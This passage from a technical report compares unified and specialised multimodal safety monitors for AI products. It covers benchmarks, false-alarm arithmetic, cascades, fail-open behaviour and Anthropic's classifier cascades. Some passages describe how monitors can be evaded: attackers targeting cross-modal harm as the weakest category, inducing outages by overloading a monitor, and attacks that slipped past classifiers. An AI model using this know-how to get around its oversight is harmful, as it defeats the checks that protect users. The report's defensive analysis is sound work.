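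The three GuardReasoner monitors allow a slightly fairer comparison, because overlapping teams built them by similar methods. GuardReasoner checks text, GuardReasoner-VL adds images, and GuardReasoner-Omni adds video and audio. The table shows the F1 score on text alone for the larger version of each.

| Monitor | Users' requests | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 80.8 | 77.3 |
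| GuardReasoner-VL, 7B | 80.0 | 75.8 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, 7B | 82.0 | 75.0 |

Scores on answers fell slightly with each addition, and those of the smaller versions did too. Covering more modalities may therefore slightly reduce text accuracy. But the base model and training data also changed each time, and scores on requests ended higher than they began.

### The comparison that would settle it

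A controlled experiment would use one base model that accepts all four modalities, such as Qwen2.5-Omni, and one pool of examples labelled under one policy. Researchers would train one copy of the model on the whole pool as the unified monitor, and four more copies as specialists, each on the examples from one modality. Repeating this with several random seeds would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

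Four specialists of 7 billion parameters have 28 billion in total, so together they might detect more than a unified monitor of 7 billion simply because they are larger. The researchers could make one comparison in which the unified monitor is the same size as each specialist and another in which it is as large as all four together.

The test material should come from collections that none of the monitors trained on. People who built neither design should run the tests, and they should first adjust every monitor to flag the same share of harmless content, say 1%. Otherwise a monitor could catch more harm by flagging more of everything. They should also report cross-modal harm separately, since a specialist cannot detect it on its own.

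Mo and colleagues trained single models and specialists on the same data, but only for text. Zhu and colleagues left one modality at a time out of OMNIGUARD's training but did not train a monitor on one modality alone, so their results can't show whether an image monitor gets better or worse when it is also trained on text, video and audio.

### An outside test of unified monitors

Omni-UBench, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, is the most extensive test of unified monitors by people other than their developers. It includes no specialists, but it measures false alarms as well as detection. Its samples come from 37 existing collections, and 78% of them are harmful. Wang and colleagues kept the original labels that fitted their ten categories of harm. They had four language models vote on the rest, and people corrected the labels when the models disagreed.

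The benchmark has five parts:

- ordinary harmful requests
- jailbreaks, which make up more than half of the samples
- ordinary harmless questions about text, images, audio and video
- harmless media paired with harmless instructions that are worded like jailbreaks
- harmful requests with the harmful part replaced by blank material.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores for catching harm, passing ordinary harmless content, and avoiding false alarms on the last two parts. MiMo-V2.5, a general model with 311 billion parameters, scored highest at 91.9, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 87.6. Neither has special training as a monitor. OMNIGUARD-7B came next with 86.0, and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B scored about 78, calculated from its component scores.

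OMNIGUARD-7B ranks above GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, the other unified monitor, because it raises far fewer false alarms. But it scored 67 for catching harm, compared with 85 for GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, so an operator might prefer GuardReasoner-Omni-7B to catch more harm. Wang and colleagues also gave every model the same instructions, which may have put GuardReasoner-Omni at a disadvantage because its developers trained it with a different template.

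#### The same request as a picture and as a video

OMNIGUARD-7B caught only 26% of the harmful videos from another benchmark, Omni-SafetyBench, and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught 8%. The benchmark presents the same 972 harmful requests in different forms, and these videos show the requests as written words, not dangerous footage. When the words appeared in a still picture, the two monitors caught 93% and 97% respectively.

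A unified monitor can therefore apply its policy very unevenly, even to identical words. Low video resolution may be part of the reason. During training, GuardReasoner-Omni received at most about 50,000 pixels from each video frame but up to 1.6 million from an image, so small text in a video may have been illegible. If resolution is part of the cause, a developer could improve detection by also sending a few full-resolution frames to an image monitor.

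Wang and colleagues trained two general models on text, image and audio examples, but no video. The share of harmful videos caught rose from 13% to 46% for Qwen3-Omni-30B and from 15% to 51% for MiniCPM-o-4.5. This supports the claim that safety training carries over between modalities, but both models also flagged more harmless videos accompanied by jailbreak-like wording. MiniCPM-o-4.5's false-alarm rate on those videos rose from 12% to 74%.

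#### Combined inputs

The next table shows how many harmful requests the two unified monitors caught when a request combined modalities. The last column gives the average for all the models tested.

| Input | OMNIGUARD-7B | GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image | 44% | 98% | 83% |
| Text and audio | 86% | 95% | 87% |
| Text and video | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| Text, image and audio | 90% | 99% | 89% |
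| Text, video and audio | 87% | 98% | 93% |

The monitors did well with three modalities at once, but in many of these requests the picture or video conveys the same harmful message as the soundtrack, so a monitor that understands either one can catch it. These scores are therefore not evidence that the monitors can detect harm that exists only in the combination. On SIUO, a set of paired texts and images that are each safe alone but harmful together, the models caught just 39% on average.

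#### False alarms on harmless inputs

The difference between the two unified monitors is even larger on harmless content. The table shows the share that each one wrongly flagged.

| Harmless input | OMNIGUARD-7B | GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text question | 2% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Image with an ordinary question | 3% | 21% | 2% | 1% |
| Audio with an ordinary question | 2% | 37% | 3% | 2% |
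| Video with an ordinary question | 5% | 47% | 14% | 2% |
| Image with jailbreak-like wording | 3% | 74% | 37% | 25% |
| Audio with jailbreak-like wording | 2% | 47% | 15% | 7% |
| Video with jailbreak-like wording | 8% | 29% | 59% | 13% |

GuardReasoner-Omni-7B flagged nearly half of the ordinary videos, so its high catch rates partly reflect a tendency to flag anything that isn't plain text. Jailbreak-like wording, such as a request to list the steps for an activity shown in the picture, greatly increased its false alarms on images but not on videos. The same kind of wording increased Gemini 2.5 Flash's false alarms on all three kinds of media. People might well type something similar about a recipe, so these errors could affect ordinary users.

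#### Monitors that flag blank content

The last part of the benchmark tests whether a monitor's verdict depends on the harmful content. Wang and colleagues replaced text with a repeated placeholder word, pictures with white rectangles, sound with silence and videos with blank footage. A monitor that still flags these replacements has no evidence for its verdict.

OMNIGUARD-7B and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B wrongly flagged no more than 2% of the blank inputs in any modality. MultiGuard, which Wang and colleagues rebuilt from the internal-signals classifier by Verma, Hines and colleagues, flagged 90% of the blank texts, 79% of the white pictures, 84% of the silent recordings and 55% of the blank videos. It also had the best jailbreak score of the main models, 95.2, so a developer who hadn't tested blank inputs might have chosen it as the strongest monitor.

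Training a model to catch harm can also make it flag blank inputs. Wang and colleagues' training raised Qwen3-Omni-30B's score on jailbreaks by 21 points, but raised the share of white pictures it flagged from 19% to 49%. MiniCPM-o-4.5 flagged no silent recordings before training and 96% afterwards. A developer can easily test any monitor, unified or specialised, on blank inputs because they need no labelling.

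### How well omni-modal models judge combinations

Two further benchmarks test the general models from which developers build unified monitors. Both include Qwen2.5-Omni, the base of OMNIGUARD and GuardReasoner-Omni.

#### Harmful requests in 24 forms

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) turned each of the 972 requests into 24 forms, giving 23,328 test items. Some forms use one modality, others add text to an image, video or recording, and the rest combine text, sound and either an image or a video. The researchers gave every item to 11 models and counted how often the models complied. They excluded cases where a model hadn't understood the input, because a model that couldn't read the picture would otherwise have seemed safe.

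All 11 models scored worse on safety as modalities were added. The score combines harmful answers with refusals. The table shows how often four of the models gave a harmful answer to a request they understood.

| Model | One modality | Media with text | Sound, text, and image or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7% | 20% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18% | 29% | 34% |
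| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18% | 47% | 60% |

These are failures to refuse, and a monitor has an easier task because it only judges the request and doesn't answer it. In Omni-UBench, which reuses these requests, monitors were not generally worse at catching harm when modalities were combined. A separate monitor may therefore be most useful for combined inputs, where the protected model is weakest.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether training fixes the problem, and found that safety training carried over only partly to new combinations of modalities. Image-text safety training reduced MiniCPM-o-2.6's harmful answers from 62% to 14% on images with text, but only from 61% to 25% when sound was included. Text-only training had its largest effect on text. Converting the training examples into matching combinations improved the results slightly, but inputs with three modalities remained the hardest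 to fix. Training a unified monitor on each modality separately may therefore not prepare it for all of them together.

#### Pairs that differ in one detail

*MCBench* more directly tests the ability to combine evidence. It contains 1,196 scenarios, each with an image, a sound clip and a written remark. The researchers wrote each unsafe scenario as a rule with several conditions that must all hold for the situation to be unsafe. They then changed one or two conditions to make a safe version, so a model that reacts to a single alarming detail will get one of the pair wrong.

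Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best models, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached about 64%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reached 55%. Gemini recognised 81% of unsafe scenarios involving physical harm but only 44% of those involving social harm, such as exclusion or exploitation.

The models' explanations mentioned fewer than half of the conditions that made a scenario safe or unsafe. They typically described the general scene, such as an office and a slamming door, but left out that an interview had ended abruptly or that someone sounded dismissive. The exact share is uncertain because another language model compared the explanations with the rules, and its judgments agreed only moderately with those of human annotators.

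The researchers then described the conditions to the models in words. Gemini caught 99.8% of the unsafe scenarios, up from 71%, but its accuracy on safe ones fell by 17 points. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B caught 99%, up from 43%, and its accuracy on safe scenarios fell by 37 points. Better perception would therefore reduce misses but could increase false alarms.

Models also did better when the researchers replaced the image with a written description of it, which suggests that a divided design, in which specialists pass descriptions to a final model, could work well. But the researchers had generated the images from those same descriptions, so the descriptions contained exactly what the scenario required. A specialist would have to identify the relevant details from the image.

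### What a transcript leaves out

A monitor that reads only a transcript can miss harm conveyed by tone or background sounds. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a monitor may also block an innocent video, because a transcript can preserve alarming words without the tone or picture that shows they are harmless.

The researchers, mostly from TikTok, compared transcripts with direct audio as input to the monitor, using three months of real traffic in more than 100 languages. One test set had about 45,500 items, of which 12% broke the rules on sexual content. The other had about 117,400, of which 8% broke the rules on violence. At least three people labelled each item. Every version of the monitor also received the same written information about the video or stream.

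The scores below summarise precision across all levels of recall. A perfect monitor would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.12 on sexual content and 0.08 on violence.

| Monitor | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Direct audio, main model unchanged | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Direct audio, whole model trained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

The fully trained audio version was clearly better than the transcript on sexual content, and their 95% intervals do not overlap (0.509 to 0.599 for audio, 0.402 to 0.495 for the transcript). The gain on violence was small enough to be due to chance. Only about two fifths of the gain on sexual content came from replacing the transcript with sound, and the rest came from training the whole model. Ye and colleagues note that the experiment can't separate the value of tone and background sounds from the effect of avoiding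 transcription errors.

Those errors can be large in some languages. Their own model's error rate on a public speech test ranged from 4.7% in Italian to 45.5% in Arabic. Improving transcription may not be enough, however. They compared two training mixes, using the same architecture and training budget. One emphasised transcription, and the other included more questions about sounds and their meaning. The transcription-heavy model made fewer transcription errors (20.3% against 29.9%) but was worse at moderation, scoring 0.459 on sexual content and 0.517 on violence, compared with 0.565 and 0.580 for the other model.

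The study gives operators good reason to have at least one monitor process the original audio, but either a unified monitor or an audio specialist such as AudioGuard can do that. The study's findings count only against a divided design in which the "audio monitor" is really a text monitor that reads transcripts.

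## False alarms, delay and cost in deployed systems

Overlapping monitors can catch harm that a single monitor misses, but they also flag more harmless content, slow the product down and use more computing power. False alarms are usually the largest problem. Almost everything people send to an AI product is harmless, so even when a monitor is accurate, most of what it flags can be harmless.

### What a second monitor costs in false alarms

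Suppose a product receives a million inputs a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful. A monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful inputs. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 9% of its flags are correct.

An operator who adds an equally good second monitor has to choose a voting rule. The table gives the daily results for two monitors that err independently and for two that share half of their misses and half of their false alarms.

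| Arrangement | Missed, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Missed, half of errors shared | False alarms, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 50 | 9,990 | 50 | 9,990 |
| Either can block (1oo2) | 2.5 | 19,880 | 25 | 14,985 |
| Both must agree (2oo2) | 97.5 | 100 | 75 | 4,995 |

If the two monitors make independent errors, letting either one block an input nearly doubles the false alarms. If they share errors, the second monitor adds fewer false alarms but also catches fewer extra harmful inputs. Either way, the second monitor raises about 200 false alarms for every extra harmful input it catches, compared with about 11 for the first. This is because the first monitor has already caught most of the harmful inputs, leaving only 50 among almost a million harmless ones.

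Requiring both monitors to agree has the opposite effect. If their errors are independent, false alarms almost disappear but misses nearly double.

If people review every flag and spend a minute on each, the single monitor creates about 182 hours of work a day, compared with about 348 for the independent 1oo2 pair.

An operator can avoid the extra false alarms by making both monitors less sensitive. If each flags 0.5% of harmless inputs, the pair flags at most 1%, the same as the original monitor. Each will then miss more harm, but if the second still catches half of what the first misses, the pair will miss less than the original monitor as long as each misses less than 10%. A fair test of overlap therefore compares a pair with a single monitor at the same total false-alarm rate.

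### Cascades

In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes whatever it flags to a stronger or more specialised one. The first monitor can have a low threshold for flagging, because its flags only trigger another check.

For example, a first stage might flag 98% of harmful inputs and 5% of harmless ones. With the same million inputs, the second stage would receive 980 harmful inputs and 49,950 harmless ones, about 5% of the traffic. If it then flagged 95% of those harmful inputs and 2% of the harmless ones, the cascade would catch 931 harmful inputs and raise 999 false alarms. It would miss 69 harmful inputs, including 20 that even a perfect second stage could not catch because the first stage had not flagged them.

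A cascade in which the second stage makes the final decision is a form of two-out-of-two (2oo2) system, because it blocks an input only if both monitors flag it. It has no redundancy against misses, even if the two models are very different. RouteGuard has the same weakness when its router doesn't send a conversation to any expert.

The main benefit is lower cost. If the first stage costs *c* per input, the second costs 1, and the first passes on a share *e*, the average cost is

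*c* + *e*.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two cascades built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to stop people from obtaining help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the earlier cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that.

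The later cascade replaced the first-stage model with a probe of the protected model's internal signals. The protected model has already computed those signals, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which reduces average computation to about 0.055 of what running the second stage on all traffic would require. This agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

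The later system does not discard the probe's opinion after the first stage. For each exchange that the probe passes on, the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. Scores from the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers, even though all of them were trained on similar data.

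This is some of the best evidence for pairing different kinds of monitors, but it has limits. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, which favours combinations, although equal weights did almost as well. They also measured whether the monitors' scores were correlated, not whether the monitors missed the same exchanges. The combination only helps with exchanges that the probe passes on, since the probe alone decides the rest.

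### Delay

When two monitors run one after the other on every input, their delays add up. If they run in parallel, the system can block an input as soon as either monitor flags it, but has to wait for both before letting an input through. Nearly all inputs are harmless, so nearly all users wait for the slower monitor. In a cascade, where later stages check only the inputs that the first stage flags, most users wait only for the first stage.

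Speech products are especially sensitive to delay because people notice pauses in a conversation. In *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) present a monitor made by their company, Emvo. They estimate that transcribing a clip takes 180 to 220 milliseconds and checking the text takes another 50 to 100, for a total of 230 to 320. Their model judges the sound directly while the transcript is being made. The table gives the delays they measured.

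| Hardware | Safety verdict | Verdict and transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 45–60 ms | 180–220 ms |
| Nvidia RTX A4000 | 90–120 ms | 280–350 ms |
| Apple M2 Pro | 250–300 ms | 600–700 ms |

On the A4000, a mid-range graphics card, producing the verdict took about a third as long as producing both the verdict and the transcript. Producing both took about as long as the estimated time for transcribing and then checking the text. The time saved comes from reaching a verdict before the transcript is ready, when no text monitor has checked the words.

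Using both the sound monitor and a text monitor would mean waiting for the transcript and then for the text monitor to check it. A system that already works this way could run the sound monitor in parallel with little extra delay, but adding a text monitor to the sound-based system could more than triple the delay before harmless speech gets through.

The VoiceSHIELD test also shows how hard it is to establish a low false-alarm rate. The monitor missed 7 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 safe ones, or 0.15%. Because that rate is based on a single false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%. On the million inputs in the earlier example, these rates would produce about 1,500 and 8,600 false alarms a day. Voice actors recorded the clips in studios, so calls from noisy places could produce more errors of both kinds.

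OpenAI can return moderation scores with a written answer, but only once the answer is complete. A developer who displays the text as the model writes it will show it before the scores arrive. Anthropic's newer classifiers check the answer in small batches as it is being written, so they can stop it partway through.

### When a monitor is unavailable

An operator also has to decide what the product does when a monitor crashes or takes too long to respond. The product can fail closed, which blocks everything until the monitor recovers, or fail open, which lets everything through.

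Suppose the monitor in the first example is down 0.1% of the time, or about a minute and a half a day. Failing closed would block about 1,000 inputs, nearly all of them harmless, while failing open would let through an average of one unchecked harmful input. Both numbers are small compared with the monitor's ordinary errors, so failing open may look reasonable if harmful requests arrive at a steady rate. But someone who notices an outage, or causes one by overloading the monitor, could send thousands of harmful requests while it lasts.

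OpenAI lets developers decide what happens when a moderation check fails. The response contains an error in place of the scores, but the model still generates its answer. The company's sample code stops on this error, so it fails closed. If a developer leaves out that step, the application could fail open without the developer realising it.

Overlapping monitors give the operator a third option, because one can continue alone while the other is down. A cascade partly allows this. If the second stage fails, the operator can block the inputs that the first stage flags, about 5% in the earlier example, and allow the rest. If the first stage fails, sending everything to the second would give it about 20 times its normal load, which could make it fail too.

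### How developers arrange their monitors

None of the widely used systems described here uses one monitor for text, images, audio and video, as OMNIGUARD does. The table classifies five current products by the designs defined at the start.

| System | What it checks | Design |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | Text and images | Unified for two modalities, with gaps for images |
| Meta's Llama Guard 4 | Text, alone or with images | Unified for two modalities |
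| Meta's LlamaFirewall | Jailbreaks, agent behaviour and code | Mixed |
| Google's ShieldGemma models | Text or images, in separate models | Divided |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Questions and answers in high-risk fields | Mixed |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's moderation model does not support audio or video, according to its feature page, *omni-moderation*. Seven of the model's 13 categories of harm, including hate, harassment and illicit advice, apply only to text. If a developer submits an image alone, the model gives it a score of zero in all seven, according to OpenAI. A hateful picture could therefore receive the same hate score as a harmless one, and the developer could not tell from that score that the picture had not been checked for hate.

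Sexual content involving children is one of the text-only categories. OpenAI offers approved organisations a separate image classifier for it, so even this mostly unified service relies on a specialised monitor for one of the most serious harms.

OpenAI said it adopted the model for its accuracy. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) says that the model, built on GPT-4o, detects harmful text and images more accurately than its predecessor, especially in languages other than English.

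Developers have little published data for predicting the errors of OpenAI's omni-moderation model. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) gives each category a score that summarises precision across all levels of recall. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 would be perfect. The scores come from tests in 2024 and cover only text. The document gives no false-alarm rates, so a developer can't repeat the million-input calculation without testing the model on their own traffic.

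They may also have to repeat the test, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that developers who set their own score thresholds may need to recalibrate them. Each upgrade would affect every product that uses the service, so it is a coupling factor that the operator cannot control.

OpenAI uses a mixed design, with checks at several points, for the image and video generators described earlier. It has also used cascades for text, including one described by Cunningham and colleagues in which a fast classifier decides only whether content concerns biology and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines the content that does. Recognising a topic is probably easier than recognising bad intent, so a first stage that filters by topic may let less harm through than one that looks for bad intent.

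#### Meta and Google

Llama Guard 4 combines jobs that Meta previously gave to separate models for text and images, although it did poorly on pictures without text.

Some of LlamaFirewall's monitors cover separate risks, while others overlap. Its code scanner can't catch a jailbreak that its jailbreak detector misses, but its check on an AI agent's behaviour may still detect that the agent has abandoned its goal.

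Google's original ShieldGemma models check text, while ShieldGemma 2 checks images. An operator who used one of each would have a divided design.

Meta and Google let other developers run these models themselves, so each operator decides which monitors to combine and what happens when they disagree. The released models are therefore not evidence of how either company arranges the monitors in its own products.

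#### Anthropic's move from two classifiers to one

Anthropic's first system used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Further testing found attacks that passed both classifiers because the request and the answer each looked harmless on its own. Cross-modal harm is the same problem with a picture and a caption. Anthropic therefore replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It later used this kind of classifier in the two cascades.

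Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. The table shows how many high-risk weaknesses these attackers found, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Weaknesses found | Attack queries | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
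| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's result is weak evidence on its own. At the older system's rate, attackers would be expected to find about four weaknesses in 226,000 queries, and they would have roughly a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer. Across the three newer systems, attackers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate, which is harder to explain by chance.

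Reading the question and answer together may not be the only reason for the improvement. The exchange classifier used a larger model than the one that checked answers in the older system, and the later systems used newer models. The rewards and some of the questions also changed between tests. The experiment still supports reading the question and answer together over checking them separately. Cunningham and colleagues note that running an output classifier alongside the exchange classifier could add protection, but they chose the simpler design and did not test the combination.

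The evidence on computing power is clearer. The final system used less than 4% of the computing power of the separate classifiers. It refused about 500 queries per million, so even if every refusal were a false alarm, its false-alarm rate would be about 0.05%, compared with 1% in the earlier example. But this system looks only for help with a few kinds of weapons. A monitor that also had to judge hate, fraud and self-harm would face many more borderline cases.

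Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the older system in 2025. Their own version of the older system refused only 0.073% of queries, so the improvement over that version is much smaller. The final system also refused slightly more queries than the cascade before it.

#### False alarms as a deliberate choice

False alarms can rise quickly when a developer worries more about misses, as Anthropic's later models show. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many queries, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries in the earlier test.

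Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, as a safety margin, the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

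The margin was widest in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which meant about 85% fewer biology queries were diverted to another model. Anthropic does not say how many of the remaining diversions are false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated from this figure.

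Diverting a flagged query to a less capable model inconveniences the user less than refusing it, because a harmless question still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current version, says that most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Claude Opus 5. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves.

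The loss can still be considerable. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% in independent tests affected by the safeguards. On a test of agents, the system passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8. Diversion may not explain the whole difference, since the diverted tasks could have been harder. The scores may not reflect later changes to the safeguards.

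Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a cascade for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything that seems related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which decides whether to block it, taking the probe's result into account. The card reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model. Its description of the cascade does not give the share of traffic that reaches the second stage or explain what happens if either stage is unavailable.

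## The designs compared on one worked example

All the figures in this table are invented, because nobody has yet tested a unified monitor, a set of specialists and an overlapping pair on the same harmful content. The example can show how the designs' error rates combine and which of those rates matter most.

| Category | Share of harmful content | Unified monitor misses | Specialists miss |
|---|---|---|---|
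| Text | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| Image | 25% | 12% | 9% |
| Audio or video | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Cross-modal | 10% | 20% | 60% |

The specialists are slightly better within each modality and much worse on cross-modal harm. A strictly divided design would miss all cross-modal harm. The 60% figure allows for specialists that pass on scores instead of verdicts, as AudioGuard's do, or that flag a part because it looks suspicious. The example also assumes that every monitor is running.

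### Total misses

Multiplying each category's share by its miss rate and adding the results gives the total:

- Unified: 5% + 3% + 2.25% + 2% = 12.25%
- Divided: 4% + 2.25% + 1.5% + 6% = 13.75%

The specialists do better on 90% of the harmful content and still lose overall, because cross-modal harm accounts for 6 of their 13.75 points.

In the overlapping design, the unified monitor and the specialists check everything under a 1oo2 rule. For text, they both miss 0.8% if their misses are independent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.3, the joint-miss formula gives

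0.10 × 0.08 + 0.3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 0.8% + 2.4% = 3.2%.

| Category | Both miss, independent | Both miss, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Image | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Audio or video | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Cross-modal | 12.0% | 17.9% |
| All harmful content | 2.1% | 5.1% |

Even with the correlation, the pair misses less than half as much as the unified monitor alone.

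### Why the correlation cannot be 0.5 in every category

For cross-modal harm, a correlation of 0.5 is impossible. It would give a joint miss rate of 12% + 0.5 × 19.6%, or 21.8%, but the joint rate can't exceed the 20% of items that the unified monitor misses alone.

*Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), a paper on investment risk, proves the general limit. For two miss rates p₁ and p₂, the highest possible correlation is

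(min(p₁, p₂) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For cross-modal harm, the highest possible correlation is (20% − 12%) / 19.6%, or about 0.41. In the other three categories the limit is at least 0.79, because the miss rates are closer together. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) suggests using the highest possible joint probability when a correlation is above the limit. With a correlation of 0.5 for the single modalities and a joint miss rate of 20% for cross-modal harm, the pair misses 6.9% in total.

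The worst case is complete overlap, where the pair misses everything the better monitor in each category misses. The total is then 4% + 2.25% + 1.5% + 2% = 9.75%, which is still lower than the total for either design alone. An operator could reach the same 9.75% without redundancy by keeping the specialists and adding one monitor for cross-modal harm that misses 20% of it. The pair does better than that only to the extent that its monitors miss different items.

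### An attacker who chooses the weakest category

These totals are based on a fixed mix of harmful content. An attacker who knows the system's weaknesses would instead send only the kind it misses most. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others.

| Design | Total misses | Misses in weakest category | Average attempts needed |
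|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | 12.25% | 20% | 5 |
| Divided | 13.75% | 60% | 1.7 |
| Overlapping, independent misses | 2.1% | 12% | 8.3 |
| Overlapping, correlation 0.3 | 5.1% | 17.9% | 5.6 |

Cross-modal harm is the weakest category in every row. The unified and divided designs have similar totals, but this attacker succeeds three times as often against the divided one.

Running the specialists alongside the unified monitor helps least with cross-modal harm, because the specialists catch only 40% of it and the unified monitor already catches most of that. With a correlation of 0.3, the specialists catch about 68% of the harmful text that the unified monitor misses, but only 11% of the cross-modal harm it misses. If they caught no cross-modal harm, adding them would not reduce the amount missed, however different the two designs were.

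In a more extreme case from Wang and colleagues' tests, OMNIGUARD-7B and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B both caught none of the disguised text requests in one collection, so pairing them would also catch none. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all of them. An operator worried about such an attacker should choose a second monitor that is strong in the first one's weakest category, even if its average catch rate is unremarkable.

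Four categories may also be too few to reveal a monitor's weak point. Suppose that pictures of weapons make up a tenth of harmful images and that a monitor misses every one. If it misses only 2.2% of the other images, its average miss rate is still 12%, but an attacker who sends pictures of weapons always succeeds. *SingGuard* (2026) reports a similar gap for Llama Guard 3 Vision, which had an F1 of 18.75% on violent images and 0.25% on images of weapons.

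Whole products also block some kinds of unsafe content better than others. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested image-editing systems and found that the GPT system allowed 14.8% of unsafe sexual images but 70.4% of unsafe political content. Gemini allowed 34.8% of the political content. If both systems had to approve each item, at most 34.8% of the unsafe political content would get through, or about 24.5% if their errors were independent.

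### The break-even share of cross-modal harm

The unified monitor's lead over the divided design depends on how much harmful content is cross-modal. Let that share be *c*, and keep text, images, and audio or video in the same proportions to each other. Across those three categories, the unified monitor misses 10.25/0.9, or 11.4%, and the specialists miss 7.75/0.9, or 8.6%, a difference of about 2.8 percentage points. On cross-modal harm, the unified monitor leads by 40 points. It therefore misses less overall when

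0.40*c* > 0.028(1 − *c*),

which is true once *c* exceeds about 6.5%. At 5%, the divided design misses 11.2% and the unified monitor 11.8%. At 20%, they miss 18.9% and 13.1%. If the specialists missed all cross-modal harm, the break-even share would fall to about 3.4%.

We don't know whether real traffic is above or below 6.5%. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection in Multimodal Publications* (2019) found that some posts on Twitter are hateful only because of how the text and image combine, but models given both did no better than models given only the text. Such posts may have been rare, or the models of the time may have been unable to recognise them.

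The same paper observes that people who write hate speech tend to compose posts that can't be identified as hate speech from the text alone. The share of harmful content that is cross-modal may therefore depend partly on the monitor. If a platform's monitors can't detect cross-modal harm, more of its harmful content is likely to take that form, which would move the share toward the range where the unified monitor does better.

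### Changing the other inputs

The unified and divided designs differ by only 1.5 points, so a modest change in one input could reverse their order. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Divided design misses less if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Unified monitor's misses: text | 10% | above 13% |
| Unified monitor's misses: image | 12% | above 18% |
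| Unified monitor's misses: audio or video | 15% | above 25% |
| Unified monitor's misses: cross-modal | 20% | above 35% |
| Specialists' misses: text | 8% | below 5% |
| Specialists' misses: image | 9% | below 3% |
| Specialists' misses: cross-modal | 60% | below 45% |

Better audio and video specialists could not reverse the ranking alone, since even perfect ones would only bring the two designs level.

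#### Cross-modal misses

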